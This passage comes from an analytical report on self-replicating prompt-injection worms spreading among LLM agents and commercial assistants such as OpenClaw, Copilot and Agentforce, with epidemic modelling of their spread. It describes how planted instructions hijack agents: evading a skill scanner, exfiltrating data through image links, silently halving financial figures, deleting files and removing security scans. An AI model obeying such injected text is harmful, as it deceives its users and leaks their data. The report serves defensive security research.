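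To spread through an add-on or a web page, an infected agent only has to pass on a name or a link. The next agent fetches the original from the marketplace or website, so every victim receives the same file. With a direct message, each agent's model has to write the text out again and may change a few words, and the next model then works from the altered version. Over several hops, the sender's claimed authority weakened and the instructions became vaguer, until a model no longer treated them as mandatory. This happened even though each infected agent compared its target's copy with its own and asked for corrections.

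Morris II declined in the same way over its later hops, because there too a model had to reproduce the text each time. Stable copies avoid this decline, but they depend on a page or package that a host can take down, and a scanner can recognise a file that never changes. Reworded copies have no central source and are harder to match exactly, but they tend to degrade as they spread.

The add-on chains were limited to five hops, so it's unclear how much further they would have gone. The team didn't specify a model for the chains, which means they used the default, MiniMax-M2.5. It was the most compliant of the five models, so the chains would probably break sooner among agents running a mix of models.

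### A second framework

Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a framework developed separately by Nous Research, to find out whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Like OpenClaw, Hermes loads instruction and memory files into the model's context and accepts skills from ClawHub. But it presents two extra obstacles to the worm. A scanner with more than 65 rules checks skills before installation, and the agent loads a skill's full text only when a conversation requires it.

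The scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The team then rewrote them to do much the same things without matching any of the scanner's rules, and all the new versions passed. In 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, the adapted worm succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw. The framework's design clearly made the attack less successful but did not prevent it.

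The web page route failed on Hermes because the framework blocks requests to local and private network addresses. An isolated testbed has to use such addresses, so this result doesn't show that Hermes would block a malicious page on the public internet.

### Finding the weak files automatically

AgentWorm's designers had to study OpenClaw to learn which file to target. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) asked whether a program could find such files without anyone studying the framework first. They tried such a program on three open-source agent frameworks, which they call A, B and C and won't name until the developers have had time to respond.

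The program takes a framework's source code and maps how data moves through it. It looks for carriers, meaning stored files or records whose contents can later reach the model. It found 31 carriers, with 11 in Framework A, 12 in B and 8 in C. Of the 31, 26 enter the context through the user prompt, which normally contains the current request or task. The other 5 enter through the system prompt, which contains the developer's and owner's general instructions.

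Zha and Wang then tested full infections on their own agents, which shared channels on Slack and Telegram. An ordinary account posted one message. An agent stored text from it in a file that the heartbeat checks for pending tasks, then read the file at the next heartbeat and posted the text to a shared channel. Another agent read the post and did the same. In each framework, the chain infected three agents without any human action after the first message. A separate chain infected three agents across different frameworks. Zha and Wang did not have to adapt the attack to each framework, so an attacker would not need to know which one the next agent runs on. How fast an infection spreads depends on the heartbeat, so an agent that checks its tasks every few minutes can pass it on within minutes.

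In one test, an infected agent with few privileges got a more powerful agent to run commands that the first could not. In another, an infected agent sent its own instructions and files to an outside channel.

Zha and Wang searched automatically for texts that would still work after a model had summarised or paraphrased them. They report that these texts kept their effect better than ordinary ones, but give no figures. If the finding holds up, the decay in the AgentWorm chains is partly due to how the text was written, and defenders shouldn't rely on decay to protect against direct messages.

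The study's measurements are much less detailed than AgentWorm's. For most tests it reports only whether an attack worked. It gives rates for two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both complied 100% of the time, but it doesn't give the number of trials, which could be five or five hundred. Both are also small models, which are generally easier to manipulate. The study is good evidence that such infections can cross from one framework to another, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would.

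### Where the text sits, and when the agent reads it

Zha and Wang concluded that a text's influence on a model depends on its position in the context. In all three frameworks, models followed planted instructions more often when they arrived in the user prompt than in the system prompt. They suggested this happens because models treat the user prompt as a direct request and the system prompt as background, and because the user prompt comes later in the context, just before the model's answer.

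The first reason conflicts with Zha and Wang's own summary of earlier research, that models generally give priority to system-level instructions. The second is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The user-prompt carriers included task lists, while the system-prompt carriers included descriptions of the agent's identity, and a planted task would stand out less in a task list wherever the framework loaded it. A better test would keep the file and the text the same and change only where the framework inserts them. Zha and Wang also give the results only as "High" and "Lower", so the size of the effect is unknown. It can't be large enough to make the system prompt safe, since AgentWorm succeeded in 84% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5 using an instruction file that OpenClaw loads there.

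The other conclusion is that reading can be more dangerous than writing. In ordinary computer security, an unauthorised write is the main threat to a system's integrity, and an unauthorised read is mainly a threat to secrecy. For an agent, reading can also change what it does next. Zha and Wang expressed a lasting infection as a sequence:

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

An attack can begin when attacker-influenced text is written to a file. The agent later loads the file into the model's context, and then takes a high-risk action such as sending a message or changing an instruction file. Days may pass between the write and the read, so a filter that examines each conversation separately can miss the connection.

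A worm that survives restarts needs to write as much as it needs to read, so Zha and Wang go too far in calling reads "more dangerous" than writes for a worm. There is still a good argument for their view, since every attack of this kind needs a read and only lasting ones also need a write. A poisoned file does nothing until a model reads it, while a malicious web page can mislead an agent that has written nothing down. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing in Framework A, the infection could spread but no longer persist. When they disabled messaging instead, it persisted but could not spread. The order of the read and the write is the more useful finding, and their proposed defence relies on it to block the sequence before the agent can act on it.

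### Default settings and laboratory conditions

OpenClaw's developers designed it for one trusted owner, and some of its defaults limit worms. The agent ignores private messages from an unknown person until the owner approves the sender, so the AgentWorm attacker needs a channel that the target already shares with others. The security guide warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools can steer those tools, and it advises against sharing such an agent among people who don't trust each other. According to the guide, indirect prompt injection remains possible even if only the owner can message the agent.

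OpenClaw also leaves sandboxing off by default, which makes the worm's spread easier. Sandboxing runs an agent's tools in a closed-off environment. It stopped AgentWorm completely in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but none of the public configurations they examined had it on. The documentation for OpenClaw's June 2026 release still describes sandboxing as optional. According to a copy of OpenClaw's introductory page from late August 2026, tools run directly on the owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. The most important default for this attack had therefore not changed five months after the version that Zhang and colleagues tested.

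The developers have made other security changes. A beta release at the end of March changed how OpenClaw handles the results of security scans when users install skills and plugins, according to OpenClaw (2026)'s release notes, which list this as a breaking change. By May, serious findings blocked a plugin's installation by default, though skills from ClawHub went through a separate process. OpenClaw also refused most attempts by an agent to change the program's settings, but AgentWorm writes to the instruction files, which are separate from those settings. Another change closed a way around the sandbox that involved the heartbeat. The flaw affected versions before 2026.3.31, including the one in the AgentWorm tests, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41329* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

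Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the developers before submitting the paper. According to the security guide, however, the developers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a control such as the sandbox. Google took a similar position when it classified Morris II as intended behaviour. The developers' policy is consistent for an agent with one careful owner, but it leaves much of the protection to settings that the owner has to find and turn on.

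Both worm papers are preprints, and their test conditions probably favoured infection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in a real channel, other conversations would make the worm's message less prominent, and people might notice an agent asking another to edit its instructions. Messaging services may also shorten or block the text. None of the five models in the AgentWorm tests came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenClaw's guide recommends the strongest available model for any agent with tools. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would lower the success rate considerably, but not to zero.

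Neither worm paper measured how many agents share channels with other agents in real use. An agent that talks only to its owner could stay infected for months without infecting others, while one in several busy group chats could expose dozens of agents in a day.

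## When an infection spreads through a population and when it dies out

Some infected applications pass the infection on many times and others never do. Epidemiologists see the same variation between people, so they use the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that each infected person causes. If R is above one, each generation of infections is larger than the last, and if it is below one, the generations shrink until the outbreak ends, even if nobody notices it.

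### A worked example

For a prompt worm that travels in messages, R is the product of three numbers:

R = m × s × p

An infected assistant sends *m* messages while it is infectious. A share *s* of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant, one that reads incoming messages and helps write outgoing ones. Each message to such a recipient has a probability *p* of carrying the infection and passing it on.

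The values here are illustrative and don't come from assistants in everyday use. Suppose *m* is 30 and *p* is 20%, which is also the rate at which Cohen and colleagues' test assistant wrote infected drafts. If 10% of recipients have a vulnerable assistant, the 30 messages reach an average of three vulnerable assistants and infect 0.6. If 40% do, the messages reach an average of twelve and infect 2.4.

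| Vulnerable share | Filter | R | New cases in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 17% | none | 1.0 | 1 |
| 40% | none | 2.4 | 80 |
| 40% | stops 60% of copies | 0.96 | 0.8 |

The threshold share is 1/(m × p), or about 17%. Near this threshold, a small increase in the share can cause an attack that would have died out to grow instead. For example, a rise from 15% to 20% increases R from 0.9 to 1.2.

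The last row shows why a mediocre filter can still be useful. A filter that misses four copies in ten protects any one mailbox poorly, but it cuts *p* from 20% to 8%, which lowers R from 2.4 to 0.96. Faster clean-up alone would work equally well. If an infected assistant sends its 30 messages over ten days, cleaning it after four days limits it to 12 messages and gives the same R of 0.96. Either measure leaves R just below 1, so a single infection still leads to 25 cases on average, counting the first, before the outbreak ends, and the attacker can then start another.

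R is also only an average. With R at 2.4, an outbreak that starts from one mailbox still dies out by chance about one time in nine, because all 30 messages may fail. R also doesn't measure how fast an infection spreads. Five generations take five weeks if people answer their email slowly, but might take less than an hour among agents that check their tasks every few minutes.

### Random meetings among a million agents

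Researchers simulated this kind of growth in 2024. Their infection rates are as dated as Morris II's, but the mathematics still applies.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated populations of agents that chatted about pictures. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a version of the image-reading model that Morris II's picture worm had targeted. Each also kept an album of the last ten pictures it had received. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered. The software then saved the picture in the answering agent's album.

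The team altered one picture so that an agent would nearly always choose it, whatever the topic, and so that both agents would then produce a harmful sentence fixed in advance. No model had to copy any text, since the software passed on the file itself. The share of agents that carry the picture then follows

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here *c* is the share of agents carrying the picture and *t* is the number of chat rounds. β is the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a clean agent who answers, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in each round. The product c(1 − c) is the chance that a random pair consists of a carrier asking and a clean agent answering. The equation halves this product because there are half as many pairs as agents.

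At the start almost every agent is clean, so (1 − c) is close to one and the share of carriers grows only if β > 2γ, the same threshold as before. A carrier infects β/2 others per round and remains a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so R is β/(2γ). Above the threshold, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, for example, R is 4 and three quarters of the agents end up carrying the picture. If γ rises to 0.4, the infection dies out.

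Above the threshold, a large population offers little protection, because the time to infect most agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. Gu and colleagues calculated that infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, assuming the malicious picture infects every agent that receives it and no agent recovers.

In a population of 256 agents with one carrier at the start, 23% had produced the harmful sentence by the 8th round, 94% by the 16th and nearly all by the 24th. In the run with a million agents, almost all had done so before the 32nd round. The team started that run with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although a caption in the paper describes it as starting from one agent. According to the equation, starting from a single album would take about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions.

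Agents recovered when newer pictures pushed the harmful one out of the album, so agents with smaller albums recovered faster. In the 16th round, 54% of agents were producing the sentence with albums of two pictures, 88% with albums of six and 78% with albums of ten. The infection spread slightly less with albums of ten than with albums of six because the harmful picture competed with more pictures. Morris II's success varied with the size of the context for a similar reason.

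Random pairing favors the attacker, since any agent can meet any other and every agent talks in every round. The simulation also provides little evidence about how infections spread through text. Written instructions, tested both as text and inside a picture, infected no agents.

### Cooperating agents and a simulated town

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied text instead. Its first experiment used a team of agents that work in sequence for one user, such as a document reader, a summariser and a writer. Only the first agent reads anything from outside, but each agent's output is the next one's input, so a self-replicating prompt in the document can reach every agent.

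In the data theft version, the agent that read the document passed the instructions to a second agent, which had access to a database. The second agent added private records and passed everything to a third. The third agent, which could run code, sent the records out. None of the three had the permissions to steal the data alone.

When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, ordinary injections rarely got past the second agent. Self-replicating injections did, but their success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared a full history, because a single agent that failed to copy the text stopped the spread. GPT-4o was easier to exploit than the weaker GPT-3.5. It was better at recognising an attack, but when it followed the injected text, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the task more reliably.

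In the second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, and infected one agent by overwriting its instructions. The infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50, so a population five times as large took only a little more than twice as long to infect.

That result depended on how the agents recalled memories. Each agent recalled only three at a time, ranked by relevance, recency and importance, and a model scored the importance from 1 to 10. The infected text normally scored about 2. When Lee and Tiwari added a line that manipulated the scoring, the text scored 10. Without that line, the infection died out after three turns. The town and the model were the same in both cases, but because of how the software ranked memories, R was above one with the line and below one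 without it.

### Shared files and a measured R

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives more recent estimates, from a simulation of assistants that never contact one another. Instead, people share the reports, notes and code that their assistants read and write. An infected assistant keeps the attack text in its memory and later puts it into a file it writes for an unrelated task. A colleague's assistant then reads the file and saves the text to its own memory.

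The researchers ran the assistants on OpenClaw with four models, one per simulation. The largest simulations had 30 people, ran for up to 60 time steps and started with three infected files. In the table, early R covers assistants infected by step 15, and later R covers those infected in steps 16 to 30. The first column of figures comes from smaller simulations with 3 to 12 people.

| Model | Infected after reading an infected file | Early R | Later R | Assistants infected in large runs |
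|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

R started above one for every model and fell as fewer uninfected assistants remained. The later figures are also somewhat too low, because an assistant infected near the end had little time to infect others.

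Exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. Clean assistants usually caught the infection when they read an infected file, but only 18% to 55% of the files they read were infected, depending on the model. Infected assistants often wrote files without the attack text, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 left it out more often than the other two models. New cases therefore rose roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, whereas Gu and colleagues had seen exponential growth.

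These estimates are rough because each model had only three large runs, which together produced 19 to 30 early infections. Kimi-K2.6's high figure is largely due to one assistant that infected 19 others. Without that assistant, the model's early R would be about 1.4. The main attack also relied on a server run by the attacker, which put a fresh copy of the text into each new file, so blocking access to that server would have made the attack much weaker.

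### Hubs and dead ends

Across the twelve large runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the traceable infections. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read author in their simulation. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections.

Epidemiologists call this superspreading, and it changes what an average R means. If *q* is the chance that an outbreak from one infection dies out by itself, a standard formula gives

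q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)⁻ᵏ

where *k* measures how evenly the infections are shared out, and a small *k* means that a few spreaders cause most of them. In the Kimi-K2.6 runs *k* was 0.37. Combined with the R of 2.4 from the worked example, that gives a *q* of about 64%, compared with about 11% when chance alone decides which messages succeed. Most outbreaks would then end early because the first victim infects nobody, and the rest would reach a hub and grow quickly. A worm that fails several times may still be dangerous. For the same reason, checking the few most widely read files should prevent a disproportionate share of infections.

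The way agents are connected can affect whether an infection spreads, even when the agents are identical. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), R was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 when a few hubs had most of the connections. That study tracked mistakes passing between agents, so its values don't apply to worms, but they show that layout alone can raise R above 1. In the smaller simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, however, measures of network structure hardly predicted how far the infection spread. Structure had less chance to matter there because every network was small and gave the infection a path to every agent.

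An application that reads messages but cannot write to anyone may still leak data or mislead its user if infected, but it adds nothing to R. An attacker can reach agents deep inside an organisation only through other agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this kind of indirect spread in teams of six coding agents. One agent started out inclined to spread an idea, and the researchers counted another as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated that idea. When the first agent could message everyone, some ideas spread widely. When it could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, adoption was low because that colleague usually failed to pass the idea on. However, the researchers had developed the texts for teams in which the first agent could message everyone, so an attacker who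 wrote texts for the indirect route might do better.

Counting infections can also understate the damage. An outbreak that reaches only three agents is serious if one of them can make payments.

### Decay, clean-up and re-infection

The formula for R treats every copy as equally good. If R instead started at 2.4 and fell by a fifth with each generation as the text got worse, the fifth generation would have fewer than nine new cases instead of 80, and the outbreak would already be shrinking. Copies do get worse when a model has to write them out, as Morris II's did over its later hops and as Zhang and colleagues found with AgentWorm's direct messages.

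The file-sharing study tested a version without the attacker's server, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The original file infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs. The infection reached a second assistant in 30% of runs, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. It died out mainly because infected assistants left the attack out of the files they wrote. Those at the first hop omitted it from 32% of their files, and those at the second and third from about 65%. Bad copying was a less common cause, since 72% to 80% of the files that carried the attack reproduced the instruction to spread it word for word. An assistant writing a short answer has little reason to include a strange paragraph from its memory. The infection spread best in settings such as healthcare operations, where people routinely hand over structured documents.

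Cleaning up an infected assistant reduces R by shortening the time it has to infect others, but the infection can persist if cleaned assistants can catch it again, as they can in Gu and colleagues' equation. With an R of 2.4, such an infection would settle permanently at about 58% of the vulnerable population, with new cases replacing the ones that recover. Removing the weakness during the clean-up is better than only deleting the text, because each repaired assistant lowers *s* for the others.

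Infected files make re-infection likely. In one of the large runs, the infections descended from one original file produced no new infections for 23 steps, then resumed spreading because infected files were still in circulation. In another, an assistant read an infected file and resisted it, but three colleagues' assistants later read the same file and became infected. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of that run's 28 cases. The researchers argue that wiping an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak while such files remain. This is plausible, but they did not test any clean-up.

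### Everyone using the same few models

A text that works on one company's model may fail on another's, so *s* should count only the assistants on which the text works. In the earlier case, 40% of recipients have an assistant that could in principle catch the worm. If four providers each supply a quarter of these assistants and the text works on one provider's model, *s* is 10% and R is 0.6. If one provider supplies half of them and the text works on its model, *s* is 20% and R is 1.2. With these numbers, the worm spreads once its text works on about 42% of the assistants, whether those assistants come from one provider or from several with the same weakness.

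A mix of models protects a population less when an attack transfers easily from one model to another. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, another image-reading model, and nearly all of them became infected. But the team had designed the picture to work against both models, so the result shows only that an attacker who prepares for a mixture can overcome it.

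*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports the cost of tuning the attack text separately for each model, which the researchers did with an AI agent. For GPT-OSS-120B this took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in charges for the target model, and for GPT-5.6 Luna it took 4,002 runs and $199. They stopped work on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs and $59, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. They expected a longer search to succeed, as it had with Luna, but did not check. Hundreds of dollars per model would not deter a serious attacker. But no simulation in the study mixed models, so the study doesn't show whether a text tuned for one would infect another. Even on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same text behaved inconsistently depending on which company hosted the model.

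Concentration also helps defenders. If half of all assistants use one provider's model, a single update by that provider can lower *p* for all of them on the same day. With thousands of self-hosted agents, each owner has to install the fix.

### Mass adoption against friction

The security writer Daniel Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), argues that the danger comes from everyone adopting such assistants at the same time. He imagines attackers who spend months collecting email addresses and other places that accept text. They wait until most people have AI reading their messages, which he expects in late 2026 or early 2027, then release a worm that steals data and forwards itself to each victim's contacts.

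Miessler offers no data, and his scenario requires injections that work on several companies' models. He also assumes a worm can spread through assistants that only read email, when it needs assistants that write email too. But his main point follows from the formula. R rises in proportion to *s*, so a worm that failed last year could succeed this year with the same text. Small outbreaks that die out are therefore weak evidence of safety while adoption is still rising.

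Papadopoulos and his team call self-spreading ideas "a real but currently limited risk". An idea about AI dominating humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Each of these effects lowers *p*, and a worm has to overcome all of them each time it spreads to another agent.

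The file-sharing study supports part of this. Most of its attacks carried harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers used dangerous goals instead, such as weakening a security control, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8%. But the attack still infected 83% and 91% of assistants on the two most susceptible models, so how much a dangerous goal slows the spread depends heavily on the model.

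Across the whole internet, the factors that slow a worm seem to outweigh those that help it spread. Many recipients have no suitable assistant, others use a different model, and most agents are not hubs. There is much more reason for concern inside a single organisation, because companies often buy the same assistant for all their staff. Suppose that only 10% of people have a vulnerable assistant, so that R across the population is 30 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6. At a company where everyone has one and 20 of each person's 30 messages go to colleagues, R among the staff is 20 × 1 × 0.2, or 4. To bring that below one, *p* would have to fall from 20% to under 5%.

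## What has been found in commercial products and deployed models

The 20% in that example comes from Cohen and colleagues' laboratory assistant. Commercial assistants have stronger defences, so the rate for them could be far lower. Most public evidence about commercial assistants comes from security researchers who found a flaw, reported it to the company and later described it. These disclosures seldom include success rates, so they can show that an attack works on a product but not how often.

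An outbreak would also take much more than taking over one assistant. The assistant would have to copy the attacker's text, the copies would have to work over several hops, and the text would have to keep spreading among real users without the attacker's help.

### Assistants that leaked data without copying the attack

In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The group called it EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described the flaw as critical and reported that the researchers believed other agents were at risk too.

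The attack took a single email, which the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents and followed the instructions in it. It put confidential information from its context, which could include messages and files, into the web address of an image in its answer. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, the request sent that information to the attacker.

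Copilot had defences against this, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described how Aim Labs got past two of them. Microsoft's classifiers, which are models trained to recognise injected instructions, missed an email that read like ordinary correspondence between people. Copilot also removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

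EchoLeak was not a worm, because the email did not make Copilot reproduce its instructions. The stolen data left in a web request, which no other assistant would read, so an attacker had to send a separate email to each victim. Even if the email had told Copilot to copy the instructions, Copilot showed its answer only to the person who had asked, and that person would have had to pass it on. Still, the first three of the five links worked in a widely used product, despite filters that the Morris II test assistant didn't have.

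Other companies' agents have had similar flaws. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce on 24 September 2026. By putting instructions in a sales enquiry form, an attacker could hijack the agent that processed it and steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce confirmed that it had fixed all three flaws by 19 August.

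Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found two more flaws in Microsoft's Copilot in 2026, as described in iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. In the first, a malicious web page made Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary. The memory persisted across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. Microsoft fixed this flaw for every customer.

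The second flaw was in Outlook. Hidden instructions in an outside email could make Copilot change the meeting times in its daily summary, tell the user that the organisation was under cyberattack, or put internal material into a reply to the attacker. The last case comes closest to a worm, because another assistant might read the reply. But in the reported attack the reply went back to the attacker, and iTnews doesn't describe the instructions being copied into it.

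The Outlook fix also requires customers to turn on a feature that tags messages from external senders, according to Microsoft's advisory. The tags let Microsoft's protections isolate untrusted content before Copilot receives it.

### One agent copying an instruction

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". According to Cross's news report, the finding came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI describes as a model that attacks other models by sending a prompt, studying the response and trying again. GPT-Red had found injections that made an agent both carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an output that others could read.

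The email case closely resembles Ana's party message. A user asked an agent to answer an email that contained hidden instructions to include the whole original message in the reply. The agent's reply therefore carried the instructions to the recipient. If the recipient had an agent that read the reply, that agent could have done the same.

Other attacks did more damage. In one, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another imitated the note an agent receives after software condenses the earlier part of its session. The agent followed the fake note and removed a security scan from a build script, which contains the instructions for assembling a program. GPT-Red also got agents to reproduce its text in code comments, which other coding agents working on the same program may read.

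The last case took place on Slack, a workplace chat service. The attack led a single agent through a series of messages, and the agent ended by sending messages of its own and reposting the injection. OpenAI's published examples all stop before a second agent has read the reposted injection.

The email and file cases used internal research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which customers never had access to. The Slack case used GPT-5.5, a model that Microsoft put into Copilot for Word in July 2026. The Slack result is therefore better evidence about products in use, although products add other protections around the model.

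All the tools were simulated. When an agent tried to send an email, the test software recorded the attempt but sent nothing. Greshake's mock email client had worked the same way. OpenAI reported no effects outside its simulations.

Even if one agent copies a worm, the next may not. In the file-sharing study, most infections died out within a few hops without help from the attacker's server. Cross gives no success rates for OpenAI's tests, so even the chance of the first copy is unknown.

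It is hard to accept OpenAI's statement that it was publishing the finding because this type of attack was new. Cohen and colleagues had defined self-replicating prompts in March 2024 and told OpenAI about Morris II before they published. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari passed such a prompt between agents with different tools. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists prompt self-replication as a known technique, with Morris II as its example. Zha and Wang had also gone further on Slack itself, where their text infected three agents in a row.

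The way OpenAI found the attack may be newer. Cross reports that the company is now making self-reproduction an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, which suggests that it wasn't one before. If so, an automated search for stronger injections produced a self-replicating one without anyone asking for it, and an attacker running a similar search might create a worm by accident. But Cross doesn't explain how OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red before the change, so this is only a possibility.

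### Copilot for Word: a copy that works again

Of these disclosures, Måløy's third Copilot finding comes closest to a worm in a commercial product. In Måløy's summary, quoted by Willison (2026), an attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material in Copilot for Word. Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the user's request, change the text it is writing and copy the instructions into the new document. Willison had often seen people hide white text in documents, but he wrote that this was the first example he had seen that copied itself.

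The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Måløy's demonstration started with a market analysis that contained hidden instructions in small white text. A person reading the page would not see them, but Word removes colour and font size before it gives a document to the model, so Copilot received the instructions as ordinary text. When Copilot used the analysis to draft a first-quarter report, it halved every financial figure and added the full instructions in small white text, without telling the user about either change.

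Måløy then began a second session, attached only the infected first-quarter report, and had Copilot draft the second-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures and added the instructions again. The first copy of the instructions had therefore worked without the market analysis, something OpenAI's examples did not show.

The errors could also build up from one report to the next. Suppose a company earned $8 million in the first quarter, but the infected report lists $4 million. If the second-quarter report repeats that number for comparison, Copilot may halve it again to $2 million. A reader who remembers the true figure would probably notice, but a reader who checks the first-quarter report could trust the $4 million figure, which is also wrong.

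Copilot can use a malicious file that the user didn't choose. Microsoft says that Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, and that its editing feature can use a system called Work IQ to find relevant material. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, for material for a quarterly report. It found and used the malicious analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. As with Morris II, the text first had to rank as relevant, which an analysis of the company's own market is likely to do.

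The attacker only has to share a document and needs no access to the victim's Microsoft account, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Once the infection spreads, it is in a file the company wrote itself, such as last quarter's report. Colleagues have little reason to distrust that file, and an investigator who finds the hidden text there may have no trace of the document it came from.

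### The human step

For each hop, a person has to start a drafting or editing task in Copilot with an infected file in the model's context. The Hacker News therefore says that the attack is not zero-click and doesn't spread by itself. It still fits the definition of a prompt worm because the attacker does no further work. But like the later version of Morris II, it relies on people doing their normal jobs.

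This step probably slows the worm more than it stops it, because people commonly start a quarterly report from the previous one. Each hop would take three months in quarterly reports and a week in weekly status reports. A file that many people use as a template could infect dozens of new documents before any of them was reused, as the most widely read files did in the simulations of file sharing.

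Microsoft says it has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web. In a company that has bought one for every employee, almost every colleague who receives an infected report could pass it on. But neither The Hacker News nor iTnews gives a success rate, and the demonstration they describe covers only two drafting sessions, both run by the attack's designer. This is enough to show that a second hop is possible in the real product, but not whether an average infected report would lead to more than one other infected report.

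A worm might spread faster through Outlook. Måløy's Outlook finding showed that instructions in an incoming email could change what Copilot wrote in a reply, and the Word finding showed that Copilot could copy instructions into its own output. An attack that did both in Outlook would be very similar to Morris II, in a product that millions of people use. The press accounts don't report that Måløy or anyone else has combined the two, and Copilot may have different protections in Outlook and Word.

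### Two fixes that did not last

Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days before he published, instead of the usual 90. Microsoft changed Copilot twice in that time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| Early April | A new version of the editing feature stops the original wording, but a reworded version later gets through |
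| 14 July | Microsoft moves Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | The full chain works on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes his findings and reports that the attack still works |

The first fix had an obvious weakness, because an attacker can express the same instruction in many ways. The second relied on a better model, but upgrading wasn't enough, because Måløy's successful test the next day used an even newer one. The reports don't show whether his modified text would also have worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls one version of GPT-5.6, named Sol, its most robust model yet against prompt injection, but the reports don't identify the version Copilot was running.

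Måløy argues that this kind of fix can't remove the weakness. A model has to read a document to decide whether it is malicious, and by then the document may already be influencing the decision. He compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. Adding a second model to check the first gives the attacker another model to mislead. According to iTnews, he also argues that a detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects.

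The argument is strong against any defence in which a model judges the text, but it doesn't cover every defence. Ordinary software could flag white text before Word removes the formatting, without needing to understand it. A program could also compare a new document with its sources and find long passages that appear in both. Neither check follows instructions in the text, so those instructions can't change its result. An attacker could evade these checks by hiding the text another way or having the model reword it, but would then face the decay that shortened AgentWorm's chains.

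Microsoft says it tries to block malicious instructions at several points, according to The Next Web, and it advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot writes. It uses classifiers when Copilot reads a document, but says they may not be available in every situation. Its email security service also inspects incoming messages. The Hacker News notes that neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether either defense detects this particular text. Microsoft accepts part of Måløy's argument. In a June post about AI memory, it wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that fixed software rules should control access to memory.

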